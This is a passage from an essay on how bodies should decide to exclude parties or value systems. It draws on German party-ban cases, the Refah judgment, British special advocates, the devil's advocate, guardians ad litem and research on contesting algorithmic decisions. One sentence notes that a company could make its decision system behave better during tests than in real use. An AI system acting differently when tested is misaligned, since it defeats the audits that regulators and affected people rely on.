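The judges abandoned the 1956 standard by requiring that a party have a possibility of success. They thought that nobody needs protection from a party that cannot achieve its aims, and that a ban does serious damage to open political debate. The usual objection is that this leaves little time to act, since a party may go from being too weak to ban to having millions of voters who would see a ban as an attack on them. The judges tried to meet this objection by requiring only that success be possible. Because of how the Nazis came to power, they refused to wait until it became probable.

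If correct exclusions caused no harm, judges who were certain of the NPD's aims should have banned it for even a tiny chance of success. Suppose instead that banning a party with intolerable aims does harm c, and that the party would do harm H if it succeeded. If its chance of success is q, and the ban would remove that chance entirely, the ban is worthwhile only when

qH > c, or q > c/H.

If the party's success would be 50 times as harmful as the ban, the ban does more good than harm only if q, the party's chance of success, is above 2%. This is why a party's prospects can matter even when nobody doubts its aims. The judges made no such calculation, and they held that Article 21 leaves no room for weighing harms and benefits case by case.

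The requirement that a party have some prospect of success would protect fewer groups in a division of the future. The NPD had to win over other Germans to carry out its plans, whereas a group with its own galaxy could carry out its plans there without persuading anyone. Prospects of success would matter more if the charge were that a group would attack or threaten its neighbours, since a weak group might be unable to do so.

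### Cutting off public money

According to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Im Fokus!* (2024), the court hinted in its 2017 judgment that the constitution could be amended to allow milder sanctions than a ban. Parliament amended Article 21 to allow them that July. In 2019, the government and both chambers applied to end the NPD's public funding. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) reports that the judges unanimously excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), for six years.

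The applicants still had to prove the party's aims and its planned efforts to achieve them, but no longer its chances of success. It makes sense to require less for a milder penalty that expires. The parties to a division of the future could likewise reduce a group's share, or review its use of that share, where taking all of it would not be justified. The danger is that milder penalties are easier to impose on groups that pose no real threat. Die Heimat had already lost its right to public funding because it did so badly in the 2021 election, so more than four years of proceedings had little immediate effect on that funding.

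### Refah Partisi and the Venice guidelines

The European Court of Human Rights also allows states to act before a party can carry out its programme. Its leading case concerned Refah Partisi, the Islamist Welfare Party, which Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved in January 1998. Refah had been the largest party in parliament, and its leader had been prime minister until the previous summer. The Turkish court relied mainly on speeches by the party's leaders. In 2003 the European Court unanimously upheld the ban. It found that Refah wanted separate legal systems for different religious communities, intended to introduce sharia (Islamic law), and had not ruled out force.

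In the Refah case, the Strasbourg judges held that a state need not wait for a party to take power and start dismantling democracy, provided that the danger is sufficiently established and imminent. That sounds stricter than the German requirement that success be "at least possible". In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court replied that the Strasbourg court lets each country take account of its own history and has approved bans on small Basque parties that condoned terrorism. But these cases do not show that the Strasbourg court would approve a ban on a peaceful party with only a remote chance of success, because Refah had already governed and the Basque parties had condoned violence.

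Refah's plan for separate legal systems is an awkward precedent for moral trade, because groups that divide up space would also live under different rules. The Strasbourg judges objected that such a system would treat people differently by religion and stop the state from protecting everyone's rights. The same objection could apply to every group in the division, including those doing the excluding. The groups could answer it by guaranteeing some rights everywhere, above all the right to leave.

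The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued narrower guidelines in 1999 that would allow bans only on parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow a democratic constitution. The NPD relied on these guidelines, but the Federal Constitutional Court answered that they are not binding and that the European Court of Human Rights considers a party's aims as well as its methods. A rule about violence is easier to apply, because accusers have to point to something the party has done or urged others to do. But it would not stop a party that planned to win an election peacefully and then take away its opponents' rights.

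### Alternative for Germany

The current dispute concerns Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with much more support than the NPD ever had. On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist". It did not publish its report of about 1,100 pages, but several media outlets did within two weeks. The AfD sued, and the service suspended the classification while it waited for an interim ruling.

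In February 2026 the Cologne Administrative Court provisionally barred the service from using the classification. The judges saw strong signs of anti-constitutional efforts within the party but were not persuaded that these efforts shaped the party as a whole. Courts had earlier upheld a lower classification, "suspected" case. The main lawsuit continues. *Verfassungsschutz begründet AfD-Einstufung vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the service filed its written reasons with the court in December, nineteen months after announcing the classification.

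The classification does not ban the party and would not bind the Constitutional Court, but it is an official accusation that can drive away a party's members and voters. It therefore matters that the AfD could challenge it immediately, which nobody can do with the American antifa label.

The AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, and Tageblatt reported on 2 December that its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, could become the first AfD politician to head a state government. Several Social Democratic state interior ministers want to examine the case for a ban. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 lawyers demanded an immediate application for a ban because they think the party's policies violate human dignity and democracy. But Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the attempt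 unwise and hopeless, according to n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026).

In n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026), the defence minister and the premier of Baden-Württemberg called for proceedings against the AfD but did not expect the court to ban the whole party. In a May 2026 poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one. By early December nobody had applied for a ban. The AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel expects an application in 2027, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

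The NPD escaped a ban because it had little prospect of achieving its aims, but a party that wins state elections could hardly escape on that ground. An AfD trial would instead depend on whether the party's most radical members represent it. A body that decides whether to exclude value systems would often face the same question, since large value systems contain factions that disagree about what their shared creed requires. Where the body can separate a dangerous faction from the rest, it should exclude only that faction.

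### Who decides whom to prosecute?

A party's rivals control all three institutions that can apply for a ban. The NPD complained in its own case that a party outside government and parliament cannot seek a ban on anyone else. The AfD makes a related complaint in *Stefan Möller* (2026), where one of its politicians attributes the calls for a ban to nervousness about the party's success. The suspicion is natural, because a successful application would remove a competitor and its members of parliament.

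The usual reply is that a party's rivals can only accuse it, and a court decides the case. In the Communist Party case, the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1956) emphasised that it was subject only to the law. The two cases against the NPD give this reply some support, since the government's side lost both. In the first, the votes of three judges were enough to stop all three applicants.

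But an independent court solves only part of the problem. The 2017 judges accepted that even a failed application for a ban seriously interferes with a party's right to compete equally. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat also choose the court's judges. During the second case, the NPD accused the Bundesrat of delaying the election of a new judge to improve its chances of winning a ban, though the court found nothing wrong with its own composition. And a court cannot try a party unless someone applies to ban it, so a dangerous party with powerful friends may never face a trial.

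The parties to a division of the future could let anyone bring a charge, including groups with no seat in the negotiations. To prevent a flood of malicious accusations, a judge could first decide in private whether the evidence deserves a hearing. The Constitutional Court makes a similar preliminary decision before a hearing on a ban. If the judge rejected a charge, the accuser could see the reasons and try again with better evidence.

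## Advocates for parties who are absent or cannot speak

The NPD could not afford lawyers, but its officials came to court and answered the charges themselves. Some value systems have nobody who could do this, because their holders may be dead, unborn, too few, too frightened to appear, or not human. The body deciding whether to exclude such a value system would then hear the accusers and have to imagine the reply. Several institutions respond by giving the absent party an advocate. This raises the questions of who picks the advocate, where the advocate's instructions come from, and how anyone would notice if the job were done badly.

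### British special advocates

In British national security cases, a party can be absent from part of their own hearing while special advocates stay to represent their interests. The Guardian's *‘Unavoidably unfair’* (2025) reported that Huda Ammori and her lawyers would have to leave the courtroom during her challenge to the ban on Palestine Action, and that the case would continue without them.

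Britain adopted special advocates because of the case of Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom it wanted to deport as a threat to national security. British judges could not examine the evidence for this, so an advisory panel did. Chahal had no right to a lawyer before the panel and received only an outline of the case against him. The panel kept its advice secret, and the Home Secretary could ignore it. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that he had no adequate way to challenge his detention. The court accepted that a state may need to rely on secret intelligence, but noted that in Canada a security-cleared lawyer could take the absent person's place, cross-examine witnesses and help to test the state's case.

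Parliament created special advocates for immigration appeals the next year, and in 2013 it allowed secret hearings in any civil case in the higher courts. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, explains that the advocate first argues that the government should disclose more to the excluded party, and then challenges whatever stays secret. The advocate represents that party's interests but is not responsible to them and takes no instructions from them. The speaker whom the Vatican appoints for an accused author has a similar role, but British advocates can also cross-examine witnesses.

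Advocates can talk freely with the excluded party until they read the secret material. After that, when they have learned what to ask, they need permission. According to the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), a court can grant it, or the government's lawyers can agree to a message under an informal arrangement made in 2016. Suppose the secret file places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 3 May. He may have a hospital record for that day, but his advocate cannot ask where he was without revealing that the date matters.

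An excluding body would face the same problem if its evidence against the religious community came from an informer inside it. The community could easily correct a misunderstood remark if the body quoted it, but the quotation might reveal who had reported the remark.

### Telling the client enough

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates cannot do anything useful unless the detainee knows enough to give them effective instructions. If the government alleges that a detainee attended a particular training camp between particular dates, he can offer an alibi even if he never sees the evidence. A bare allegation that he supports terrorism gives him nothing specific to rebut. The court found the disclosure insufficient in the case of one detainee,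 where the government had openly shown that large sums passed through his bank account but had kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism.

Britain's highest court applied the ruling four months later to control orders, which placed restrictions such as curfews on suspects. Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, reports that all nine judges agreed that an order could not rest solely or decisively on material the suspect had not seen, even in summary. The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) states the rule as a requirement that the suspect be able to give the special advocate effective instructions. The judges also abandoned their earlier view that disclosure might be unnecessary if the secret evidence seemed unanswerable. An American court rejected similar reasoning in the Mojahedin's case a year later.

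One of the nine, Lord Hoffmann, followed the European ruling but thought it was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders. The government did drop some orders rather than disclose more. If those suspects were dangerous, this made the public less safe. The Supreme Court did not require the same disclosure in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), where an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance sued for discrimination. Losing a share of the future for thousands of years is much more like detention than like losing a job, so a body that excludes a value system should at least meet the stricter disclosure standard.

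### The advocates' own criticisms

Special advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. When ministers proposed extending secret hearings to ordinary civil cases, 57 of the 69 advocates on the official list objected. UK Human Rights Blog's *Extension of secret hearings would be “fundamentally unfair”, say Special Advocates* (2012) reports that they called the procedure "fundamentally unfair", with or without special advocates. They asked why Britain could not give security clearance to a party's own lawyers, as the United States did for some detainees. The Criminal Bar Association's *Response to the Justice and Security Green Paper* also reports their view that they often have little realistic chance of answering the secret case.

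The advocates preferred the older rule of public interest immunity, under which a court excludes sensitive evidence and neither side can use it. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, gives the best reply in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which is that excluding the evidence can also hurt the person challenging the government. A campaign group won a case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia because the judges could read secret documents that the older rule would almost certainly have kept out. Ouseley concluded that the 2013 law was achieving its aims and had let courts try cases that would otherwise have collapsed. His terms of reference did not allow him to consider whether Parliament should have passed the law.

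An excluding body could combine the two approaches by refusing to rely on secret evidence against a value system while letting an advocate use secret evidence in its favour. This would sometimes let a dangerous party in. But the case against a value system would consist mostly of texts and forecasts, so it should rarely depend on secret evidence.

Ouseley found serious practical problems. The government had promised advocates a searchable database of secret judgments so they could cite earlier rulings, but by 2013 the project had stalled. The courts later set up a library of paper copies in a secure part of the building, but no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it. He did not think this had given the government an unfair advantage, because the government's lawyers had no database either. But they could sometimes find old rulings in their own files or ask a colleague.

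Ouseley also found that many claims for damages settled after the government and the special advocate had learned what the secret evidence was, but before the claimant had seen any more of it. The claimant then had to accept or refuse an offer knowing less than anyone else involved. Ouseley recommended letting advocates attend settlement talks, but the UK government rejected this because it thought they had little to contribute and might reveal secrets. The parties to a moral trade should follow Ouseley's recommendation. If the religious community offered to guarantee its members the right to leave, its advocate should help negotiate the terms.

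Parliament had required the review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley to conduct it until 2021 and did not respond to his report until May 2024. Rozenberg's *Secret courts in crisis* (2024) reports that 25 advocates, including 16 KCs (senior barristers), were refusing new cases that month until they got proper support. The government then accepted many of the recommendations, including the database. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, one of the leading advocates, complained that even these promises lacked dates and concrete steps. Secret hearings have continued. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications to use them in the year to June 2025, including 12 from ministers.

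### Who controls the advocate's papers?

Some of the first detainees refused to deal with their special advocates. The government's law officers appointed the advocates and also advised the ministers who had detained the men. Since 2005 the excluded party has almost always chosen an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. In 2006 the government set up a support office for advocates. Its staff work for the Government Legal Department, which represents the other side, but they are supposed to act independently.

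An incident in January 2026 showed that this independence was fragile. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She had kept files and notes from a similar case that had settled, and used them to argue for wider disclosure. In December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour. On 20 January a government security officer emailed her that staff would collect the files that day. She replied that she was out, asked for another date and refused to let them take her notes. The officer had already left and did not see her reply. The staff opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of them came from the group of lawyers defending the government in al-Libi's case.

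Lawyers at the intelligence agencies had also discussed reporting her to her regulator. Chamberlain, the judge in the case, found no basis for suggesting that she had acted improperly. He did not find that the agencies had an improper motive, or that the entry was unlawful, since staff in her chambers had let the team in. He also held that an advocate needs permission to use secret documents from one case in another. But he called it "glaringly inappropriate" for someone from the opposing legal team to look through her safe, and criticised the support office for not resisting. The government apologised, and after a hearing in February it returned everything.

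Nobody appears to have read her notes, and the court corrected the mistake within weeks. It's still worrying that this happened to one of the country's most experienced advocates after she had been effective. An excluding body should not store its opponent's papers, employ its opponent's staff or have any say in whether its opponent keeps working.

### Canada after *Charkaoui*

The European judges who praised Canada's system in 1996 mistakenly thought that security-cleared lawyers worked in the Federal Court. Those lawyers worked for a watchdog, the Security Intelligence Review Committee. In the Federal Court, a judge read the secret evidence with nobody there to oppose the government. Canada used this court procedure for security certificates, which let it detain and deport non-citizens as threats.

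In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure in which a person could be kept from knowing the case against him. However conscientious the judge was, that person could not tell the judge what was missing or wrong. The court named Britain's special advocates as one possible remedy, and Canada's Parliament introduced special advocates in 2008. The judge appoints them from an official list, taking account of the person's preference.

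Canadian advocates, like British ones, need permission to communicate about the case once they have read the secret file. But in *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to grant permission generously and to refuse only where the government shows a real rather than speculative risk of a harmful leak. It also held that the person named in the certificate must remain reasonably informed throughout. If the government cannot keep them informed without endangering security, it must withdraw the evidence or the whole certificate.

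In Adil Charkaoui's own case, a judge ordered the Canadian government in 2009 to disclose more to him. Ministers withdrew the evidence instead and admitted that the rest could not support the security certificate against him, which the judge then quashed. Nobody outside the secret hearing can tell whether the government's full case was strong.

### The devil's advocate

Canonisation, the process by which the Catholic Church declares someone a saint, always concerns a dead person. Traditionally, the candidate's supporters had their own lawyer, and a Church official called the Promoter of the Faith, better known as the devil's advocate, argued against the candidate. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia* (1907), the office dated from 1587, and its holder had to write down every possible argument against the candidate, even ones that seemed slight.

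The office of devil's advocate guarded against wrongful admission to sainthood, which the Church does not expect to withdraw. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system already has accusers, so it would instead need to appoint someone to find every argument for admitting the system. It could keep the rule that the advocate must raise even slight arguments, because an advocate allowed to drop weak points will probably drop some that look weak only to people who don't share the creed.

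John Paul II changed the canonisation process in 1983. A *relator*, who works more like a historian than an advocate, now oversees a single account of the candidate's life that is supposed to include the unfavourable evidence. The Promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and reports the result. The Church can still hear from real opponents. In 2001 it interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, about her case.

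John Paul II went on to canonise 482 people, compared with about a hundred under all earlier twentieth-century popes. The devil's advocate may have been holding the numbers down, as people often conclude, but these figures don't show that he was. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of the 482, and almost all of them had already been beatified, the stage before sainthood, under the old rules. John Paul II also halved the number of miracles normally required, gave local bishops more of the work, and wanted saints from countries that had few.

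Measuring the office's effect would require knowing how many candidates the Promoter stopped and how many of the objections that stopped them were sound. A count of successful candidates isn't enough to establish either. Similarly, if an excluding body appoints an advocate and then excludes fewer value systems, the drop alone doesn't establish the advocate's effect, because the advocate may have exposed weak cases or the accusers may have brought different ones.

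### Can an assigned advocate change minds?

In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Brown and Rogers, tested whether an assigned dissenter works as well as a sincere one. Small groups discussed a problem while one member defended a minority position. In some groups this member sincerely held the position. In others, everyone knew that the member was playing an assigned role. Some of these groups did not know the role-player's real opinion, some knew that the role-player disagreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the role-player agreed with it.

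Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of role-player. Adam Grant reports in *Originals* (2016) that they came up with 48% more. Even a role-player who believed in the position was less effective when the group knew the role had been assigned. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

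Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found something similar when they put 201 managers and employees into groups of three and tracked what information they asked for before choosing between options. Groups tend to look for support for the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These experiments probably make assigned advocates look weaker than they would be in a formal hearing. The participants were colleagues in a short discussion and, unlike judges, had no duty to answer each argument. The studies also measured how people thought and searched for information, not whether they reached a just decision. Courts rely on lawyers who are openly paid to take a side, but those lawyers usually have a client and witnesses who mean what they say. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system should therefore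 hear sincere believers wherever it can find them, and use an assigned advocate to test evidence and organise the case. If the believers are afraid, it could hear them anonymously.

### Children, future generations and animals

A court appoints a guardian *ad litem* to represent a child or an adult who cannot conduct a case. American law has required a representative for children in abuse and neglect proceedings since 1974. The guardian usually argues for the child's best interests, which may differ from what the child wants. In England the child's lawyer normally takes instructions from the guardian, but must take them from the child if the two disagree and the child is able to give them.

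The representative of a value system should start from what its holders want. A guardian who thought preventable illness was bad for people might sincerely serve the religious community's "best interests" by giving up everything it asked for. But the community's children may need a separate guardian, because its advocate would be defending the way their parents want to raise them.

Nobody can ask people who don't yet exist what they want. In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints about the environment and intervene in court cases. Under a new constitution in 2012, the commissioner became a deputy to a general ombudsman and lost much of the office's independent power. Wales created a similar post in a 2015 law. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations. A body that rejects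 a recommendation must publish its reasons.

The Welsh law uses seven goals, including a thriving Welsh language, in place of instructions from future people. The goals are reasonable, but people chose them in 2015, and their descendants may care about other things. The problem would be much worse over thousands of years. An advocate for future people could avoid some of this problem by defending their freedom to choose, without claiming to know what they will value. That would usually mean opposing permanent exclusions, because future people might want to readmit a value system that everyone now rejects.

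Animals, by contrast, exist and have preferences but cannot explain them. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, asked a New York court to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo and send her to a sanctuary. The group relied on evidence from scientists who study elephants, while the zoo said she was already well cared for. New York's highest court rejected the case five to two in 2022, holding that the right to challenge unlawful detention belongs only to humans.

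Nobody had appointed the group to speak for Happy. It may still have been right about her, and she would have had no case without a volunteer, but a volunteer may have other aims. PETA, an animal rights group, sued on behalf of a macaque over the copyright in photographs the monkey had taken of itself. It settled with the photographer and then tried to drop the appeal. In 2018 the appeals court refused to allow this, and complained that PETA seemed to be using the monkey as a pawn for its own goals.

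### What an advocate needs

| Advocate | Who chooses | What guides the advocate | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| British special advocate | Usually the excluded party, from a cleared list | Talks before reading the secret file, and the summary given to the party | The judge, since the party cannot see the secret work |
| Promoter of the Faith before 1983 | The Church | A duty to raise every objection | The candidate's lawyer replies, and the pope decides |
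| Guardian *ad litem* | The court | The child's interests, and sometimes wishes | The court, and an older child who disagrees |
| Welsh commissioner | Ministers | Seven goals set by law | Public scrutiny, but not by future people |
| Nonhuman Rights Project | Itself | Its own aims and scientific evidence | The court |

The absent party cannot fully check the advocate's work in any of these cases, so an excluding body should let whoever is closest to that party choose the advocate. Living holders should pick their own, even if the body considers their choice eccentric. If a creed's holders are all dead, scholars of the creed and members of related traditions could propose someone, and neither the accusers nor anyone who would gain from the exclusion should have a veto. The advocate could be a person or an AI system, if the system proved reliable.

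An advocate whose client cannot give instructions needs a written substitute for them. Before reading the accusations, the advocate could publish a statement of the value system's tenets, sources and internal disagreements. An advocate who starts with the accusations may describe only the parts that the value system's enemies dislike. Adherents and scholars could then correct the published statement. If the value system is deeply divided, one statement may not be enough, and its factions should have separate advocates.

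The advocate also needs to see everything the excluding body has read, including evidence that helps the accused, and to be free to contact holders of the value system at every stage. If the body has to keep a source secret, it should follow the Canadian rule and prove that a particular question would cause a real risk. Money for experts and travel should come from a fund that the body cannot cut, and the advocate should have access to all earlier rulings.

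Finally, someone should review the advocate's work after each case. Former advocates and representatives of the excluded group could read the full record and publish what the advocate missed. A serious omission should reopen the case, because a party should not lose its share through the mistake of an advocate it did not choose.

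## Algorithmic decisions: what people need in order to contest them

Even a good advocate can do little with a statement of reasons that nobody can check. Researchers who study automated decisions know this problem well, because banks, employers and governments now use algorithms to turn people down. Being refused a loan matters far less than losing a share of the future, but this research describes with unusual precision what someone needs in order to show that a decision is wrong.

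The refused loan applicant in Stewart's example had an explanation from the bank but no way to check it. To contest the refusal, she would also need to find out whether different facts would have changed the result. She could then choose what to check instead of relying on what the bank chose to explain.

Contesting a decision also differs from what researchers call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as by paying off a debt. Offering recourse means assuming that the refusal was right. An excluding body would be offering recourse if it told the religious community which parts of its creed to change, but this would do little to help a community that had never met the criterion for exclusion.

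### Stewart's 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. The cases date from 2012 to 2025, are mostly American, and concern jobs, housing, healthcare, credit, welfare benefits, criminal justice and online platforms. Stewart coded a case as "full access" if the challengers obtained the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. "Partial access" meant that they had only outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. Stewart counted challengers as successful if they won a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

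| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the cases that had ended, challengers with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. That one win came when California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Good explanations seemed to make no difference. Challengers with access won between 92% and 94% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. The challenges failed in all four cases where people received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

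All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, though the notes on one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, also cite an anti-terrorism law. Stewart concludes that the challenger must first get the evidence, and the law must then recognise the claim.

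Stewart does not claim that access caused the victories. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, people who get the evidence and find nothing may give up, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the answer about access was the same 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that another researcher would have agreed.

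Stewart's figures have other limits too. In borderline cases, Stewart coded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is also a sign of a strong case. Some challengers, such as Uber drivers in the Netherlands, were suing for access, so they won by getting it. In at least three of the failures without access, arbitration agreements blocked suits against Uber or Lyft, and more evidence might not have helped. The counts also vary. Another of Stewart's tables has 1 success in 13 without access, and Stewart describes three failed cases in the text as having had access but codes them in the list of cases as having none. People probably do need evidence to win, but we can't tell from these figures how many more would win if everyone had it.

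### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", which would let people test the system that turned them down. A rejected applicant would have 30 days to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the score changed, without seeing the system's internal workings. The company would have to use the version of the system that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

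In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, though it doesn't get her the job. In the appeal, the employer has to justify the difference.

Someone still has to decide which changes should make no difference. An employer might argue that "25 years" of experience is more informative than "extensive" experience, and Stewart leaves that dispute to whoever hears the appeal. A company could also make its system behave better during tests than in real use, so Stewart wants regulators to run their own unannounced tests.

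### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives formal definitions of a contestable decision. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if she would not. A bank wants to lend to exactly the applicants who would repay, but it cannot observe y in advance, so it lends when the probability of repayment is above some threshold t.

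Let x be the true facts about the applicant that the bank takes into account, and r(x) the real probability that someone with those facts would repay. The decision that the facts warrant is

w = 1 (lend) if r(x) > t, and w = 0 (refuse) otherwise.

The bank doesn't know r. It has a model that produces an estimate m, and it has recorded facts x′, which may contain errors. Its actual decision is

d = 1 if m(x′) > t, and d = 0 otherwise.

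The decision is *normatively contestable* if d ≠ y, meaning the bank misjudged what the applicant would do, and *epistemically contestable* if d ≠ w, meaning it misjudged what the facts about her warranted.

An example from the paper's appendix, applied here to loans, shows how epistemic and normative contestability can differ. The only relevant fact about an applicant is a number x between 0 and 1, which is also the real probability of repayment. The bank's threshold for lending is 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.8 will probably repay, but the model estimates 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the bank refuses her, and that refusal is epistemically contestable. An applicant with x = 0.2 also gets an estimate of 0.4, and the facts warrant his refusal. But one in five people like him would repay. If he is one of them, his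 refusal is normatively contestable, even though the bank did what its rule required.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. If the facts warrant approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. So a bank that picked one of these models at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that was wrong about her. This does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal was warranted, the model that refused her was right.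 The disagreement mainly shows that her result depended on which model the bank happened to pick, which is a good reason to review the decision.

An applicant can contest a bank's refusal on the ground that it used wrong facts. For example, the bank may have mixed her up with someone of the same name. If she proves the mistake, and the model would approve her on the correct facts, the bank should reverse the decision. It could refuse to do so only by questioning the model it relies on. To make this challenge, she needs to see her file and be able to run the model on the corrected facts.

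One ground for contesting an algorithmic decision is **neglected evidence**. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the software never took into account. The accusation may have been reasonable given the software's data, but it is no longer reasonable once the professor has seen the drafts. This ground is the hardest to use in practice because no model exists for weighing the drafts, so the student has to argue for how much they should count.

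### Do counterfactual explanations help?

Many researchers had hoped that people could contest decisions with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these explanations are not enough. They trained a model on German credit data and found an applicant whom it rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. It makes little sense that asking for more money would help, so the model is probably making a mistake, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller one.

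In the faulty bank model, the applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. Their real chances of repaying are 20% and 26%, so the bank should have refused them both. The refused applicant could fairly complain that the bank treats two nearly identical people differently. But almost every model makes some mistakes, and finding one in a similar case does not show that the decision about him was wrong.

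Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful. They consider evidence useful if it is strong enough to trigger a review, even if it is too weak to overturn the decision. The odd result about the larger loan might well justify a review. They also point out that some counterfactuals reveal a wrong in the decision itself. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, he has grounds for a challenge even if the model predicts job performance accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections like this one, so the two papers are mostly compatible.

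People may not get the counterfactual they need, because many are true of any one decision and a company can choose a harmless one, such as "you would have got the job if you had a PhD". Discrimination may also appear only when characteristics are combined. A woman who isn't white might learn that neither being white nor being a man would alone have got her the interview, although being both would have. With ten suspect yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to try. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own queries, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They accept a limit on the number of queries, because unlimited queries could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. For simple errors in the record, they think it is better to show people the record itself.

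The religious community could use this sort of test to find out whether it was really excluded for heresy. If the excluding body used an AI system to assess creeds, the community could submit its own practices under the name of a more popular religion and see whether the assessment changed. Human judges would remember the first version, but the body could give the two versions to separate panels.

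### What European law provides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where an exception permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. But the article does not describe how a challenge should work.

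In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what people can find out about automated decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice then held that such a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. If the company says that this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).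 The Court of Justice treated secret evidence in a similar way in Kadi's case, and a body that excludes a value system could do the same with confidential methods.

The ruling covers only explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to test a model with other inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree about their case, but the judges did not recognise either right. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026.

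Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. When an organisation uses AI in one of these ways to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not give the person a right to test the system or to have the decision changed.

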